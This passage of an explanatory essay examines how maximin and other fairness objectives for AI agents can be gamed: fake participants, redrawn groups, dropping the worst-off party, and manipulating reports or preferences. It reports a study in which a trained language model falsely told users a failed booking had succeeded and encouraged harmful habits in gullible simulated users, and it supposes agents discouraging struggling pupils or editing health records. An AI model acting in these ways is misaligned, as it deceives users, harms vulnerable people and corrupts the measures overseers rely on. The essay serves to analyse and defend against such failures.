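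A single fake participant can determine the minimum by reporting the lowest utility, while the plain average is vulnerable mainly to large numbers of fakes or fakes who claim extreme utilities. Averaging over the worst-off fraction is a compromise. In a population of 1,000, the bottom 5 per cent contains 50 people, so one fake among them has a fiftieth of the weight.

Another defence makes similar entries share their influence. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops it for social media posts. If an attacker adds 900 versions of one message to 100 unrelated posts, ordinary sampling gives the attacker 90 per cent of what users see. The paper's method groups posts with the same close neighbours, gives each group equal weight, and averages the results over many definitions of "close". Nearly identical copies then get about 1 per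 cent in total, however many there are, so the attacker has to write messages that really differ to gain more.

These weights can protect a weighted sum but have no effect on a plain minimum, which counts every party in full. Similarity can also mislead, because, as *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out, identical reports may come from independent observers and very different ones from a single source. A thousand people with the same genuine complaint could be counted as one.

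Besides duplicating people, attackers can duplicate answers. According to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but language models are more likely to produce near-duplicates, such as the same answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Near-duplicates can shift the rewards a model learns from people's choices, and those rewards may determine which group looks worst-off.

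### Redrawing the groups

Anyone who can merge groups can raise the minimum without helping anybody. Suppose three equally large groups have average utilities of 1, 6 and 7. Merging the first with the third produces two groups with averages of 4 and 6, so the reported minimum rises from 1 to 4. Splitting a group can lower the minimum and change who gets priority. Suppose one group has an average of 5 and another has an average of 6, with half its members at 2 and half at 10. The group at 5 has priority at first, but if the other group is split into its two halves, the members at 2 gain priority instead.

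*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) describes a subtler case in which a system favours only blue men and green women. If the four combinations of colour and gender are equally common and being favoured is worth 1, blue people, green people, men and women all average 0.5. Blue women and green men get nothing, but a maximin objective over the four broad groups does not reflect this. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) notes that such patterns can arise with or without intent, and proposes checking a very large class of subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

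That makes it harder to hide a badly-off subgroup, but somebody still has to choose the attributes. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (2021) asks who has the power to choose them, and whether South Asians, for example, should be a separate group or part of a larger Asian one. A developer can also try many attributes or measures and report whichever makes the system look fairest. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) shows on real datasets that this is possible.

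Annotators may be able to create a group when an algorithm does the grouping. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) observes that weighting methods based on expectation-maximisation largely assume honest reports. MaxMin-RLHF uses expectation-maximisation to sort annotators and ignores group size, so a few people who coordinate unusual choices might form their own group and gain as much protection as a much larger one. This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack on MaxMin-RLHF.

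### Dropping the worst-off party

An agent that affects who is present can raise its score by removing the worst-off party. With utilities of (1, 6, 7), dropping the first party raises the minimum from 1 to 6, although nobody is better off.

| Objective | All three parties | First party dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 4.67 | 6.50 |
| Minimum | 1 | 6 |
| Sum of logarithms (ρ = 1) | 3.74 | 3.74 |
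| Sum of −1/u (ρ = 2) | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| Sum minus half the gaps | 8 | 12.5 |

If the agent drops a party at 1, only the plain sum falls. The sum of logarithms stays the same because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and it would rise if the agent dropped a party at 0.9. At ρ = 2 every party's term is negative, so dropping any party, even the best-off, raises the score. Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to average utilitarianism, which seems to count the disappearance of an unhappy person as an improvement.

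Small actions could be enough. A tutoring system could discourage struggling pupils until they quit, or a clinic's system could make booking difficult for patients who are hard to treat. People may also leave on their own, as in the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues described, and their leaving may raise the score. The (1, 6, 7) case is an arithmetic example, not observed behaviour of an agent trained on a maximin objective.

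The designer can prevent this with a fixed roster, a list of parties drawn up before the agent acts. A party who leaves stays on the roster with an estimate of their current welfare, so the minimum remains 1 until that party is better off. Treating missing data as zero would also remove the incentive to lose people with positive utilities, but it could send help to people who left because they no longer needed it.

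A maximin agent should count potential newcomers from the start, because otherwise it may have a reason to turn them away. Suppose it serves two people with welfare levels of 6 and 7, and admitting an outsider would raise that person's welfare from 1 to 3. If the agent counts only the people it serves, admitting the outsider lowers the minimum from 6 to 3. If it counts the outsider from the start, admitting them raises the minimum from 1 to 3. But this requires a list drawn up in advance, which may miss people who arrive later, and somebody has to decide who belongs on it.

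### Raising reports without raising welfare

Even with a fixed roster, an agent can change what people report. If the first party's report rises from 1 to 6, a maximin reward rises by 5, whether the agent has solved that party's problem or only persuaded them that it has.

Language models have learned to do something similar in experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

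In simulated therapy conversations, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The researchers gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up 2 per cent of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while treating everyone else normally. An average over all conversations could easily hide this behaviour.

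Mixing safety examples into training improved the model's results on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results come from trained models, but the users were simulated and the objective was user ratings in general, not the lowest rating. A maximin reward might strengthen the incentive to manipulate people who report low welfare, because their reports alone would determine the reward, but this is still a prediction.

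### Changing what people want

An agent can also make people easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this with small mathematical models in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one model, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first showing gives a reward of −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at 100. If the system scores each step by his preferences at the time, three showings give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him increases its total reward.

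Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Their models have only one person, but the argument applies to each party in a maximin objective. For instance, a badly-off party who comes to expect little may report a high utility and lose priority.

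*Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts they saw shifted the emotions they expressed. This is evidence that digital systems can influence people on a large scale, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to reshape preferences for reward. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that personalised systems might gradually reshape preferences for commercial or political ends, but presents this as a risk, not an experimental finding.

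A designer can reduce the incentive by measuring welfare against a fixed standard, such as health, income or access to food. Rawls's primary goods are one such standard. Under a fixed standard, the agent gains nothing by persuading hungry people that they are content. However, the standard may miss what matters to a particular person, or stay the same when their needs change for good reasons. It also protects people only if the agent cannot tamper with the measurements. A clinic's system that keeps its own health records could still raise the measured welfare of its worst-off patients by editing the records.
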